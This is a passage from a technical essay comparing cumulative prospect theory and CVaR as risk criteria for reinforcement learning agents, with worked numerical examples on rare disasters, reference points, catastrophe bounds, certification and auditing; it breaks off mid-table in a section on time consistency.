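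People have at least two attitudes to rare danger, so a designer who wants an agent to share the human attitude has to choose one. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of vaccination. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. Doctors have the same figure but also remember many children who had no reaction, so the two groups may disagree about the vaccine even though they accept the same odds.

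A reinforcement learning agent learns as the students with the buttons did, by trying actions and observing the results. If it copied their choices, it would probably take too many risks with rare disasters. If a designer instead applies CPT's curves to the frequencies in the agent's data, the agent resembles a person who has read the odds, which is safer when the rare event is a loss. But a designer who chooses CPT's curves because they are safer is no longer using human behaviour as the standard, and could just as well choose the proportional hazards transform or CVaR. No choice of curve helps if the disaster never occurred during training.

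### Whether inflated probabilities protect against model error

Prashanth and colleagues based their argument about model error on a stock with a rare gain, so a fair test for safety uses a rare loss instead. Suppose a robot can accept a sure loss of 11 or take a gamble that it believes has a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000. The gamble's average loss is 10, so a robot that minimises average loss takes it. If the true chance is 0.2%, the average loss is 20 and the robot has made the wrong choice. Under CPT, the gamble is equivalent to a sure loss of 43.9 at 0.1% and 75.0 at 0.2%. A CPT robot therefore accepts the sure loss of 11 in both cases, and the error does no harm.

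The example depends on the sure cost being 11. If it were 60, the CPT robot would gamble at an estimate of 0.1% and accept the sure cost at 0.2%, while the robot that minimises average cost would gamble at both. Doubling the estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% reverses the average-cost robot's choice when the sure cost is between 10 and 20, and the CPT robot's choice when it is between 43.9 and 75.0, a range about three times as wide. Inflating probabilities changes which sure costs make the decision sensitive to a small error in the estimate, but doesn't make the decision less sensitive to errors in general.

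A more defensible version of the argument treats the inflation as a safety margin. If the robot estimates the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, CPT gives the same certainty equivalent as an average-cost agent that puts the chance at 0.44%. The margin therefore covers a true chance up to 4.4 times the estimate. It shrinks as the disaster becomes more likely, so an estimate of 1% counts as 2.55%, one of 20% counts as 21.4%, and one of 50% counts as only 40.8%. For likely disasters, CPT makes an underestimate worse.

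The right margin also depends on how much evidence supports the estimate, which CPT doesn't take into account. One crash in 100 test runs and 10,000 crashes in a million runs both give an estimated crash probability of 1%. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, roughly the highest probability that is still plausible given the data, is 4.7% in the first case and 1.02% in the second. CPT weights the crash at 2.55% in both cases, which is too little protection after 100 runs and far more than necessary after a million. CVaR at 5% has the same defect, because it weights the crash at 20% in both cases.

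Actuaries face this problem when they insure something new, and Wang proposes using the proportional hazards transform to allow for estimation error. The actuary chooses $r$ according to how reliable the estimate is. In Wang's example, an insurer prices a warranty for a new computer that costs $100 to repair. If the estimated chance of a breakdown is 1% and experts agree on it, Wang sets $r = 0.97$, and the insurer charges 1.15 times the expected loss. If they disagree and have little confidence in the estimate, he sets $r = 0.87$, and the insurer charges 1.82 times the expected loss. With $r = 0.87$ and a breakdown chance of 0.1%, the multiple rises to 2.45.

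The same method suits the two sets of test runs. An index of 0.67 raises the estimate of 1% to 4.6%, close to the confidence limit after 100 runs, while an index of 0.996 raises it to 1.02%, which matches the limit after a million. On Wang's suggested scale, risks with an index from 0.500 to 0.799 are "extremely ambiguous". CPT's loss curve, with its exponent of 0.69, therefore inflates the probability of a rare loss about as much as an actuary with hardly any reliable evidence would, even when the evidence is excellent. Wang warns that premiums are sensitive to the index, especially when it is small, so choosing it still takes judgment.

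Model errors can also add good outcomes that don't exist in the real environment. Suppose a fault in a simulator gives one policy a 0.1% chance of a false return of 1,000. This adds 1 to the policy's average return, but under CPT that chance alone would be worth as much as a certain return of 8.1. A training algorithm that compares many policies is then more likely to choose one that scores well mainly because of an error. CVaR at 5% excludes the false return because it averages only the worst 5% of episodes.

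## Risk seeking below the reference point

With the 1992 parameters and the reference point at zero cost, a CPT agent prefers a 90% chance of a cost of 100 to a certain cost of 80. It is risk seeking for any single loss with a probability above about 24%.

### Why the agent gambles to avoid a sure loss

One cause of risk seeking below the reference point is the value function's diminishing sensitivity, which makes the function convex for losses. Suppose an agent can swap a sure loss of 50 for an even chance of losing 0 or 100. The swap is equally likely to remove the first 50 units of loss or add another 50, which matter less. Based on the value function alone, the agent therefore prefers the swap.

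The other cause of risk seeking is the weighting curve, which gives a 90% chance a weight of only 77.5%. Kahneman and Tversky call the underweighting of probable outcomes relative to certain ones the certainty effect, and say it contributes to risk seeking when the alternative is a sure loss. If a certain cost of 100 becomes 99% likely, the average cost falls by 1, but the CPT certainty equivalent falls by 6.2.

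The table separates the two causes for a single possible cost of 100.

| Chance of the cost | Average cost | Certainty equivalent, curvature only | Certainty equivalent, weighting only | Certainty equivalent, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 13.4 |
| 25% | 25 | 20.7 | 29.4 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| 90% | 90 | 88.7 | 77.5 | 74.8 |
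| 99% | 99 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 93.8 |

Curvature always makes the agent more willing to gamble. Probability weighting makes it less willing when the loss is unlikely and more willing when the loss is likely. Weighting has a larger effect than curvature when the loss is more than 50% likely. The gap between the average cost and the certainty equivalent is widest when the loss is about 80% likely. At that probability, the agent prefers the gamble to any sure cost above 63.3.

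The pattern is reversed for gains, and the switch between risk seeking and risk aversion also comes at a probability of about 24%. Tversky and Kahneman call the combination the fourfold pattern. People are risk averse about likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec attributes this to a weighting curve that is above the true probabilities when they are small and falls below them at about one third.

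Papers on reinforcement learning often shorten this to "risk averse with gains, risk seeking with losses", which is wrong for rare events. As an example, *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* claims that people prefer a 10% chance of losing $5,000 to a sure loss of $500. With the 1992 parameters, the gamble is as bad as a sure loss of $668, so a CPT agent would accept the sure loss of $500. Lepel and Barakat repeat the example with a sure loss of $100 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000. That gamble is as bad as a sure loss of $255, so the agent would again choose the sure loss.

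### A trained agent that takes the worse gamble

Lepel and Barakat tested whether a trained CPT agent switches between caution and gambling as people do, using a pair of two-armed bandits, which are reinforcement learning problems with one state and two actions. In the gain version, one action always returns 2 and the other returns 5 or 0 with equal probability. The loss version reverses the signs, so the agent chooses between a sure −2 and an even chance of −5 or 0.

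They set the reference point at 0, the exponent of the value function at 0.6 and the loss multiplier at 2.5 for both versions. For comparison, they trained one agent on average return and another on an exponential utility that is always risk averse. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds.

The average-return agent chose the gamble for gains and the sure option for losses, which is the better action on average both times. The exponential agent chose the sure option both times. The CPT agent took the sure gain but was the only agent to gamble on the loss, accepting an average loss of 2.5 to avoid a sure loss of 2. The gamble is also worse than the sure loss in the worst case and under CVaR at every tail fraction.

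Five runs would be few for a complex task, but we can check this one by hand. The paper's main text describes a weighting curve that underweights a 50% chance, while the settings in its appendix appear to leave probabilities unchanged. The result holds either way, because even without weighting, an exponent of 0.6 makes the gamble equivalent to a sure loss of only 1.57.

The switch from the sure gain to the gamble on losses depends on the exponent. With the full 1992 parameters, the gamble is equivalent to a sure loss of 2.04, so the agent would narrowly prefer the sure loss of 2. It would also choose the sure gain, so the switch would disappear. If the sure loss were 2.1, the agent would choose the gamble and the switch would return. The experiment therefore shows that CPT can produce this behaviour in a trained agent, but not how often it would do so with the standard parameters.

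Lepel and Barakat present the switch to risk seeking below the reference point, known as the reflection effect, as an advantage of CPT because neither of the other objectives can reproduce it. That is reasonable if the goal is to match human choices, but the switch is a defect in an agent that has to limit harm.

### An agent that has fallen behind its target

Whether an outcome is a loss depends on the reference point, so a designer can make the agent cautious or reckless by moving that point, without changing the environment. Suppose the agent can take a sure return of 48 or an even chance of 90 or nothing. The gamble is riskier and returns only 45 on average. The table gives the gamble's certainty equivalent, expressed as a return, under the 1992 parameters.

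| Reference point | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | Sure 48 |
| 50 | 37.3 | Sure 48 |
| 90 | 53.3 | Gamble |
| 200 | 49.9 | Gamble |
| 1,000 | 49.3 | Gamble |

The agent switches to the gamble when the reference point rises above about 75. Of the five reference points, 90 makes the gamble most attractive, because winning would exactly cancel the loss. When the reference point is far above any outcome the agent can reach, the value function is almost straight over the relevant range. The agent still gambles because the weighting curve gives the bad outcome a weight of only 45.4%.

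This matters because a reference point is often a target, such as the expected operating level in *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2025), a paper on communication systems. Suppose a robot's target for a shift is 50, and an early fault reduces its return by 40. The sure 48 now leaves it 42 below target, while the gamble leaves it either on target or 90 below. These are the same gains and losses as in the row for a reference point of 90, so the robot gambles after a fault, even though it takes the sure 48 on a normal day.

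CVaR is translation invariant, so an agent that minimises it makes the same choice before and after the fault. CPT makes this robot take more risk after the fault, whereas the earlier robot, which had used 40 units of its charge, had good reason to become more careful after its loss.

Lepel and Barakat describe a medical example, which they did not test, in which an agent advises a doctor on treating chronic pain. They expect the agent to prescribe opioids when a patient's pain is well above the patient's reference level, and a risk-averse agent to mostly avoid them. They see the first agent's behavior as sensitivity to the patient's needs, and it may be. However, if someone records the reference level as 3 for a patient who is used to 5, the agent will treat the patient's usual pain as a loss and may accept a risk of dependency to remove it.

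In a simulation of Bitcoin trading, lower reference points gave higher CPT values. The definition implies this, since any given return is a larger gain or a smaller loss when measured from a lower reference point. The result doesn't show whether agents with higher reference points traded more recklessly, which a safety engineer would want to know.

### Gambling near a catastrophe

Gambling can be sensible if every cautious option leads to ruin. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that an agent with no CPT features will sometimes gamble. The agent maximises its average discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less.

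The model is a line of states numbered by their distance from a catastrophe at state zero. Once the agent reaches state zero, it can never leave. At each step it chooses a safe action, which moves it a fixed distance, or a risky one, which moves it up or down at random. The reward is the distance moved, with a penalty for reaching zero. Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of parameters.

In growth settings, both actions improve the agent's position on average, the risky one by more. In the main example, the safe action gains 1, while the risky one gains 24 with probability 65% and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent still takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, because a single loss there would cause it.

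In decline settings, both actions make things worse and the risky one is worse on average. The example has a safe action that loses 16 and a risky one that gains 30 with probability 40% and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The catastrophe has a penalty of 100,000, and each step of delay discounts the future by 5%. Within 16 units of zero, the safe action leads to ruin at the next step. From a distance of 10, it has a value of

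$$-16 - 0.95 \times 100{,}000 = -95{,}016,$$

while gambling now and playing optimally afterwards is worth about −86,800. The agent gambles, and it did so near the catastrophe in all 69 decline settings that Chen tested.

The model also produces something like loss aversion. In growth settings, when the agent is far from the catastrophe, a loss lowers its expected future reward by more than an equal win raises it. With a 5% discount, the ratio of the loss's effect to the win's is 1.55 if wins are 55% likely, 2.14 at 65% and 4.34 at 80%. The ratio at 65% is close to CPT's 2.25, but the ratios vary so much that no single multiplier would probably suit every environment. Adding CPT's loss aversion would also count the same danger twice if the designer has already modelled the catastrophe properly.

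Chen claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is enough to produce such patterns. The paper doesn't argue that such catastrophes explain human behaviour or that human loss aversion is optimal, and it leaves out probability weighting, framing and reference dependence. The model has one dimension, two actions and one boundary, and the comparison with one-off gambles is an analogy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, was given no description of the environment, but the values it learned correlated at 0.98 or higher with the exact ones, so the agent doesn't need to know the odds in advance to produce these results.

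This is a weak defence of CPT, because the gamble near ruin is the better choice on average once the agent counts later consequences. The −5 in the bandit has no later consequences, and a CPT agent can gamble there anyway. CPT also ties risk-taking to the wrong feature, the agent's position relative to its reference point. In a growth setting, an agent close to catastrophe should be careful, but a CPT agent may gamble if its reference point is well above its current position.

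The example exposes a weakness in CVaR. The worst 5% of episodes end in ruin at the next step under either action, and the risky action adds a larger immediate loss. An agent that minimises CVaR at 5% therefore picks the safe action, which leads to certain ruin, and gives up a 40% chance of lasting longer. If a patient will certainly die without a dangerous operation, most of us would want the operation. An agent that maximises average reward would also choose it, so CPT isn't needed to produce this choice.

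Lasting longer is also different from being safe. In Chen's decline settings, the agent eventually reaches the catastrophe under every policy, so gambling only delays it. The agent gambles because discounting makes delay valuable, and without discounting it would take the safe action. The model also leaves out harm to others. A robot with a nearly empty battery might cut across a busy road to reach a charger, and the model would include only the robot's own survival.

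The designer can often add a better option. If the agent in the example could shut down in a controlled way with a loss of 50,000, it would do that at a distance of 10 instead of gambling. In desperate situations, giving a system a tolerable way to fail seems more promising than training it to favor gambles that are unlikely to succeed.

### Making the loss side cautious

One possible repair is to raise the value function's exponent for losses above 1, which makes the function concave there, so each further unit of loss matters more than the last. This alone does not remove risk seeking if the weighting curve stays the same. To stop the agent being risk seeking about a single loss, the exponent must be at least 1.14 if the loss is 50% likely, 2.42 at 90% and 5.6 at 99%. No exponent works for every probability, because the curve becomes infinitely steep near certainty. High exponents also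 distort the treatment of rare losses. At 2.42, a 1% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a sure loss of 26.

Alternatively, the designer can keep the human curves and put the reference point at the worst possible outcome, so that everything counts as a gain. In the corridor, this raises the certainty equivalent of pushing through from 40.8 to 62.6, and the robot takes the detour. But the agent then treats a 90% chance of a cost of 100 as equivalent to a sure cost of 85.2, so it still gambles when disaster is likely. The designer must also know the worst outcome in advance.

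The agent is never risk seeking among losses if the designer removes the convexity of the value function and replaces the loss weighting curve with a concave one, such as CVaR's or the proportional hazards transform. If the designer applies this version to a separate total of harm, with the reference point at zero, every outcome is a loss or neutral, so the loss multiplier scales all losses equally and cancels out. If the value function is also linear, the result is a coherent distortion risk measure.

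Lepel and Barakat do something similar for gains to make an agent cautious. One of their risk-averse curves has a slope of 0.5 up to a probability of 90% and a slope of 5.5 above it. For returns above the reference point, this curve gives exactly an equal mixture of the average return and the average over the worst 10% of episodes.

Loss aversion survives the repair only when returns can fall on both sides of the reference point. With straight value lines, the standard multiplier of 2.25 and no probability weighting, the agent maximises

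$$\mathbb{E}[R] - 1.25\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_0 - R)^+\big],$$

the average return minus a penalty for falling short of the target $x_0$. An agent that is certain to miss its target is then risk neutral, so in the earlier example it would take the sure 48 even with a target of 90. CVaR's second formula contains a similar penalty for exceeding the reserve $t$, but there the minimisation sets the reserve, whereas here the designer has to choose the target.

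The repaired objective no longer describes the students whose choices produced the 1992 parameters, because they were risk seeking about likely losses.

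## What a bound on each criterion guarantees

Someone has to approve a delivery robot before it enters a hospital, perhaps based on a single number. The developer might report that the CVaR of cost at 5% is at most 10, or that the CPT value of the return is at least 0. We can compare the two bounds by the highest probability each allows for a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000.

### What a CVaR of at most 10 rules out

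A CVaR bound of 10 on the worst 5% of episodes means, by definition, that those episodes have an average cost of at most 10. The other 95% have costs no higher than these, so the average cost over all episodes is also at most 10.

The chance of a cost above 10 must also be below 5%. If at least 5% of episodes had costs above 10, the worst 5% would all have costs above 10, and so their average would be above 10. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states this result for any distribution and any loss function.

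A bound on catastrophes needs one more assumption, that costs are never negative. Kim and colleagues build this into their problem by giving every step a cost between 0 and a fixed maximum. Let $q$ be the chance that an episode costs at least $L$, where $L$ is above the ceiling $\beta$. All these episodes fall within the worst $\alpha$ share, and they alone contribute at least $qL/\alpha$ to its average. Therefore

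$$\frac{qL}{\alpha} \le \beta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{\alpha\beta}{L}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 5%, $\beta$ = 10 and $L$ = 1,000, the chance that an episode's cost reaches $L$ is at most 0.05%, or one episode in 2,000. No stronger bound is possible from this information, because a policy whose cost is 1,000 in 0.05% of episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR of exactly 10.

An engineer who also knows the 95% quantile can do better. *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015) sets out the method, due to Nemirovski and Shapiro. The chance of a catastrophe is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a cost of $L$. They replace the jump with a ramp that is never below it, so the average of the ramp can only overstate the chance. If the ramp starts at the 95% quantile $t$ and reaches 1 at $L$, the reserve formula for CVaR gives

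$$P(C \ge L) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)^+\big]}{L-t} \le \frac{\alpha(\beta - t)}{L - t}.$$

If the quantile is 8, the bound falls from 0.05% to 0.01%.

A ceiling of 0.5 on the average cost would also limit the catastrophe to 0.05% of episodes. But it would rule out a policy that costs 1 in every episode, whose CVaR is only 1. The CVaR ceiling limits the catastrophe to the same frequency and allows more small routine costs.

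The assumption about negative costs makes a large difference. Suppose a policy costs 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes and saves 1,000 in all the others. Half of its worst 5% of episodes are catastrophes and half are savings, so its CVaR is 0 and it meets the ceiling easily. Keeping harm in a separate total that savings can't reduce prevents this.

### CVaR ceilings and chance constraints

If a regulator cares only about how often costs exceed 10, a chance constraint can limit that probability. A CVaR ceiling of 10 is stricter. A policy that costs 20 in 3% of episodes and nothing otherwise exceeds 10 less than 5% of the time, but its CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes is 12, so it breaks the ceiling. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes CVaR as the tightest convex approximation that guarantees a chance constraint, but adds that it is often too conservative in practice and leads to noticeably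 worse solutions.

The stricter CVaR bound also accounts for how far a cost exceeds the limit, which a chance constraint, like a quantile, ignores. If a 4% chance of a cost of 11 becomes a 4% chance of a cost of 10,000, CVaR rises from 8.8 to 8,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) nevertheless limits the probability of exceeding a budget, which it describes as a natural way to express a safety requirement.

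The choice of criterion hardly matters when the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, shows that a CVaR ceiling on such a cost is equivalent to a chance constraint with a lower limit. For example, a ceiling of 0.01 at a tail fraction of 5% allows a catastrophe in at most 0.05% of episodes.

If the designer assigns a catastrophe infinite cost, any positive chance of it makes the CVaR infinite, so a policy can meet a CVaR bound only by removing the danger completely. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) points out that CVaR approximations can become useless for this reason. A chance constraint still works because it doesn't depend on the size of the cost.

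### Why a floor on the CPT value does not limit disasters

Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of losing 1,000, a 1% chance of gaining 9,100 and otherwise no effect. With the reference point at zero and the 1992 parameters, the loss contributes −167.1 to the CPT value and the gain contributes 168.4. The total is 1.3, so the policy meets a floor of 0 even though it loses 9 on average and has a catastrophic loss in one episode in ten.

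The same construction works for any floor, any size of loss and any chance of disaster below 100%. The power value function has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in some of the remaining episodes always offsets the loss. Stronger loss aversion only increases the gain required. Raising the loss multiplier from 2.25 to 10 increases the gain needed for a CPT value of 0 from about 9,000 to about 49,000.

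A floor on the average return has the same weakness, because it too lets gains offset harm.

Limiting the possible gain bounds how often a policy can incur a large loss. If no episode can gain more than 100, a policy with a CPT value of at least 0 can lose 1,000 in at most about 1.5% of episodes. If gains can reach 1,000, that bound rises to 21%. An exponential value function limits the value of gains even when the gains themselves are unlimited, but it also limits the negative value of losses. With equal curvature for gains and losses and the standard loss-aversion multiplier and probability weights, even an enormous loss can occur in up to 21% of episodes.

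A lower bound on a policy's CPT value guarantees that a person with the assumed preferences would find the policy at least as good as some sure return. This is useful to someone who will receive both the gains and the losses, but much less useful to a pedestrian whose injuries are counted in the same total as the operator's profits.

### A ceiling on losses alone

CPT does better if the designer applies it to a separate total of harm with the reference point at zero, so that there are no gains. Suppose the policy must be no worse than a sure cost of $\beta$. A catastrophe of size $L$ or more with probability $q$ contributes at least $w^-(q) \times 2.25\,L^{0.88}$ to the measured loss, and the sure cost has a loss of $2.25\,\beta^{0.88}$. The multiplier cancels, which leaves

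$$w^-(q) \le \left(\frac{\beta}{L}\right)^{0.88}.$$

For $\beta$ = 10 and $L$ = 1,000, the weight can be at most 0.0174, so the ceiling guarantees that the probability of a catastrophe is at most 0.29%. That is nearly six times the probability that the CVaR ceiling allows. The table gives the highest probability of a catastrophe that each kind of ceiling allows when set at 10.

| Size of the catastrophe | Average cost | CVaR at 5% | CPT certainty equivalent |
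|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 344 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 126,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2.4 million |

For very rare events, $w^-(q)$ is close to $q^{0.69}$, so the CPT bound falls roughly as $(\beta/L)^{1.28}$, faster than the CVaR bound. The CPT bound becomes tighter when the catastrophe's cost reaches about 53,000 times the ceiling (530,000 here). If the designer lowers CVaR's tail fraction to 1%, the CPT bound becomes tighter only at about 18 million times the ceiling.

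The CPT ceiling is weaker for common costs. A policy that incurs a cost of 15 in 80% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a certainty equivalent of 9.5, so it meets a ceiling of 10 although its average cost is 12. A ceiling of 10 on either CVaR or the average cost would exclude it.

### The numbers that someone has to defend

To defend a CVaR ceiling, the designer has to justify both the tail fraction and the level of the ceiling. Neither has a correct value, but people can debate both without knowing any risk theory.

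They can also work backwards from the catastrophe. Suppose a regulator will accept a cost of 1,000 at most once in 100,000 episodes. Since $q \le \alpha\beta/L$, one way to meet this limit is to keep the tail fraction $\alpha$ at 5% and lower the ceiling $\beta$ to 0.2, which rules out almost any routine cost. Another is to keep the ceiling at 10 and lower the tail fraction to 0.1%.

Setting a CPT floor requires choosing the floor's level, a reference point and at least four parameters: the exponent of the value function, the loss multiplier and one parameter for each of the two weighting curves. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* treats the reference point and these functions as specific to each agent. A regulator would therefore have to decide whose to use, such as the operator's, the patient's or those of the median student in Tversky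 and Kahneman's 1992 study.

Using only losses removes the multiplier and the curve for gains, but the remaining choices have a large effect. In every row of the next table, the policy must be no worse than a sure cost of 10.

| Version of CPT | Highest possible chance of a cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1992 parameters, reference at zero cost | 0.29% |
| No curvature in the value function | 0.13% |
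| Reference at a cost of 10 | 0.09% |
| Prelec's weighting curve with $\eta = 0.65$ | 0.018% |
| No probability weighting | 1.7% |

Prelec's curve is the most awkward case for a regulator because the approved limit would be worded the same under it as under the standard curve. The two curves nearly match on ordinary gambles, but Prelec's allows only a sixteenth as many catastrophes. It also lowers the catastrophe size at which CPT becomes stricter than CVaR at 5% from about 53,000 times the ceiling to about 57 times.

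### Where the CVaR guarantee stops

A CVaR ceiling limits the average cost in the tail but not the worst cost. A one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 500,000, with zero cost otherwise, has a CVaR of 10 at the 5% level, so a ceiling of 10 allows it. Only a separate limit on the largest possible cost, or a worst-case criterion, would exclude it.

The guarantee also applies to one episode at a time. If a catastrophe occurs in 0.05% of episodes, a robot that makes 1,000 independent trips a year has a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe that year.

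A more serious limitation is that the bound holds only for the cost distribution in testing. If the CVaR was exactly 10 in testing and the new hospital adds a one-in-a-thousand event with a cost of 1,000, the CVaR rises to about 30. By the dual representation, a CVaR of at most 10 keeps the average cost at or below 10 under any model that multiplies no probability by more than 20, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a model that adds a new event.

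*Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026) notes that the CPT value is generally not Lipschitz continuous, so the change in value can exceed any fixed multiple of a small change in the distribution. CVaR does have such a limit when costs are bounded, because moving a share $\delta$ of the probability raises it by at most $\delta/\alpha$ times the largest possible cost.

Designers can widen the guarantee by imposing the ceiling on a set of distributions. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee* (2022) does this by requiring the highest CVaR in the set to stay below the ceiling. The guarantee then holds if the new hospital's distribution belongs to the set, an assumption designers have to justify. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*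 (2026) protects against a different change, in which an adversary tampers with the agent's observations. It certifies a lower bound on performance under an exponential utility, so the result doesn't carry over directly to CVaR or CPT.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the system as conditions change. It updates a single setting after every round, making the system more cautious when its recent tail costs are too high. This keeps the CVaR of the costs already incurred close to a target, even if an opponent chooses the costs. After $T$ rounds, the proven limit on any excess over the target shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $1/T$ in similar work on average cost. At a tail fraction of 5%, the constants in the theorem imply about 1.3 million rounds before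 that limit falls to a tenth of the range of possible costs, though results in practice may be much better. Because the guarantee applies to past rounds taken together, people can still be hurt in individual rounds before the system becomes cautious enough.

A reported CVaR can be wrong even when the cost distribution hasn't changed. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier algorithm that computes CVaR from a normal approximation to the costs. For example, if a policy costs 1,000 in 0.1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a CVaR of 66 at a tail fraction of 5%, although the true value is 20. At a tail fraction of 0.1%, it gives 107, although the true value is 1,000. Gao and colleagues instead fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of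 extreme values, to the high costs and limit an extreme quantile. This should describe the tail better, but a quantile limit still doesn't restrict the size of the costs beyond it.

### When the cost leaves out the harm

No bound can protect against harm that the cost function doesn't count. Discounting is a common example, because it gives later costs less weight. Kim et al. and Gao et al. both limit discounted totals. With a discount of 1% per step, a catastrophe that costs 1,000 at step 500 adds only 6.6 to the total. A policy that causes this catastrophe in every episode, and no other harm, would meet a CVaR ceiling of 10. CPT applied to the same total would have the same problem.

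Harm can also be hard to measure. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sentence that a program gives a toxicity score of 0.85 might be very toxic at work but acceptable in a historical study. A limit on the scores of a language model's answers could therefore hold while people still received answers they considered harmful.

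Their remedy is to let the program filter the answers but to choose the cut-off using human ratings. They collect human ratings for a sample of prompts, calculate an upper confidence limit on the CVaR of the rated harm at each cut-off, and choose the loosest cut-off where that limit is below the target and stays below it at every stricter cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the program's scores are a poor guide to the human ratings. In that case the filter may have to reject most answers, and a model that refuses every prompt meets any target.

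This guarantee requires that new prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, and the main theorem holds only as the sample grows large. The theorem covers any distortion measure with bounded, sufficiently regular weights, which includes CVaR. It does not cover CPT's inverse-S curve, because that curve is infinitely steep at a probability of zero. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also controls CVaR directly, but its guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. It also requires a loss that always moves in the same direction as the controlled setting.

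### Certifying and auditing a limit

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) gives an algorithm that certifies the chance that an episode's cost exceeds its budget. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, calculating this chance for every combination of state, remaining budget and time. It rounds the budget down and each cost up, so rounding can overestimate the chance but never underestimate it.

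The algorithm doesn't know the environment's probabilities, so at every step it uses the least favourable ones consistent with its data. The ranges of consistent probabilities describe the environment and not a particular policy, so the algorithm can use the same data to certify any policy, including one it picks after seeing the data. If no policy passes, it returns "unresolved" instead of its best guess.

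The conditions are demanding, however. The environment must have a finite number of states, each action must have few possible next states, and the algorithm needs a simulator that it can start from any state. Lu and Yi also assume a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, but don't claim that it can do so quickly. The required sample size includes a term proportional to $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin between the allowed chance of a violation and the chance under a comparison policy. If the limit is 0.05%, $\rho$ can't exceed 0.0005, so $1/\rho^2$ is at least 4 million for each pair of state and action.

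An auditor who has only a record of past costs can test whether a reported CVaR is too low. The Basel rules already require banks to make a similar check by comparing their risk models with the losses that followed. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies a recent test for CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the bank's figure is too low. If the figure is adequate, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can check the result after every observation and stop at any time without raising the rate of false alarms.

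One simulation used heavy-tailed losses and a forecaster who reported only half of the true CVaR and half of the true quantile. To have a 90% chance of detecting this underreporting with a threshold of 20, the auditor needed 1,582 observations at a tail fraction of 1% and 4,132 at 0.1%. When the forecaster reported 60% of the true values, the auditor needed 2,609 observations at 1% and more than 6,000, the largest sample tested, at 0.1%.

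The test has the least power when the quantile is right and only the losses beyond it are understated. At a tail fraction of 0.1%, 6,000 observations were too few for a 90% chance of detection, even when the forecaster reported only a tenth of the true gap between the quantile and the CVaR. The stake grows only when a loss exceeds the predicted quantile, which happens about six times in 6,000 observations. The regulator who lowered the tail fraction to 0.1% to keep catastrophes below one in 100,000 would therefore have a stronger guarantee that is much harder to check.

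A limit can also hold overall but fail in particular conditions. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops audits of predicted quantiles that account for such conditions, and warns that a valid but coarser test may be unable to detect a violation that appears only in a finer breakdown. Suppose a robot makes equally many trips by day and by night, and exceeds its predicted 95% quantile in 1% of day trips and 9% of night trips. An audit of the combined record would find that it exceeds the quantile in 5% of trips, as promised.

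## Whether the agent keeps to its plan

A criterion such as CPT or CVaR ranks whole plans before an episode begins, but the agent acts one step at a time and may apply the criterion again along the way. The criterion is time consistent if the rest of the best plan is still best from every state the agent can reach. Average cost is time consistent because the average over an episode is a weighted sum of the averages from each state that may come next, so the best plan must also be best from each of those states. CPT and CVaR are not time consistent when the agent applies them to the cost of the whole episode.

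An agent with an inconsistent criterion can behave in three ways. A committed agent follows the plan it chose at the start, even if it would later rank another plan higher. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and assumes each time that it will stick to it. A sophisticated agent can't bind itself either, but it predicts its later choices and plans around them. A trained policy with fixed parameters is a committed agent, while a robot that repeatedly replans from its current state is a naive one.

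### A CPT robot that changes its mind

Suppose the delivery robot finds the corridor blocked on only 10% of trips and has no other costs. At a blockage, it can take the detour at a cost of 45, or push through with an even chance of a cost of 100 or nothing. The reference point stays at zero cost. The table gives the CPT disvalue of each option before loss aversion, which multiplies every entry by 2.25 and so does not change their ranking.

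| When the robot chooses | Detour | Push through | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
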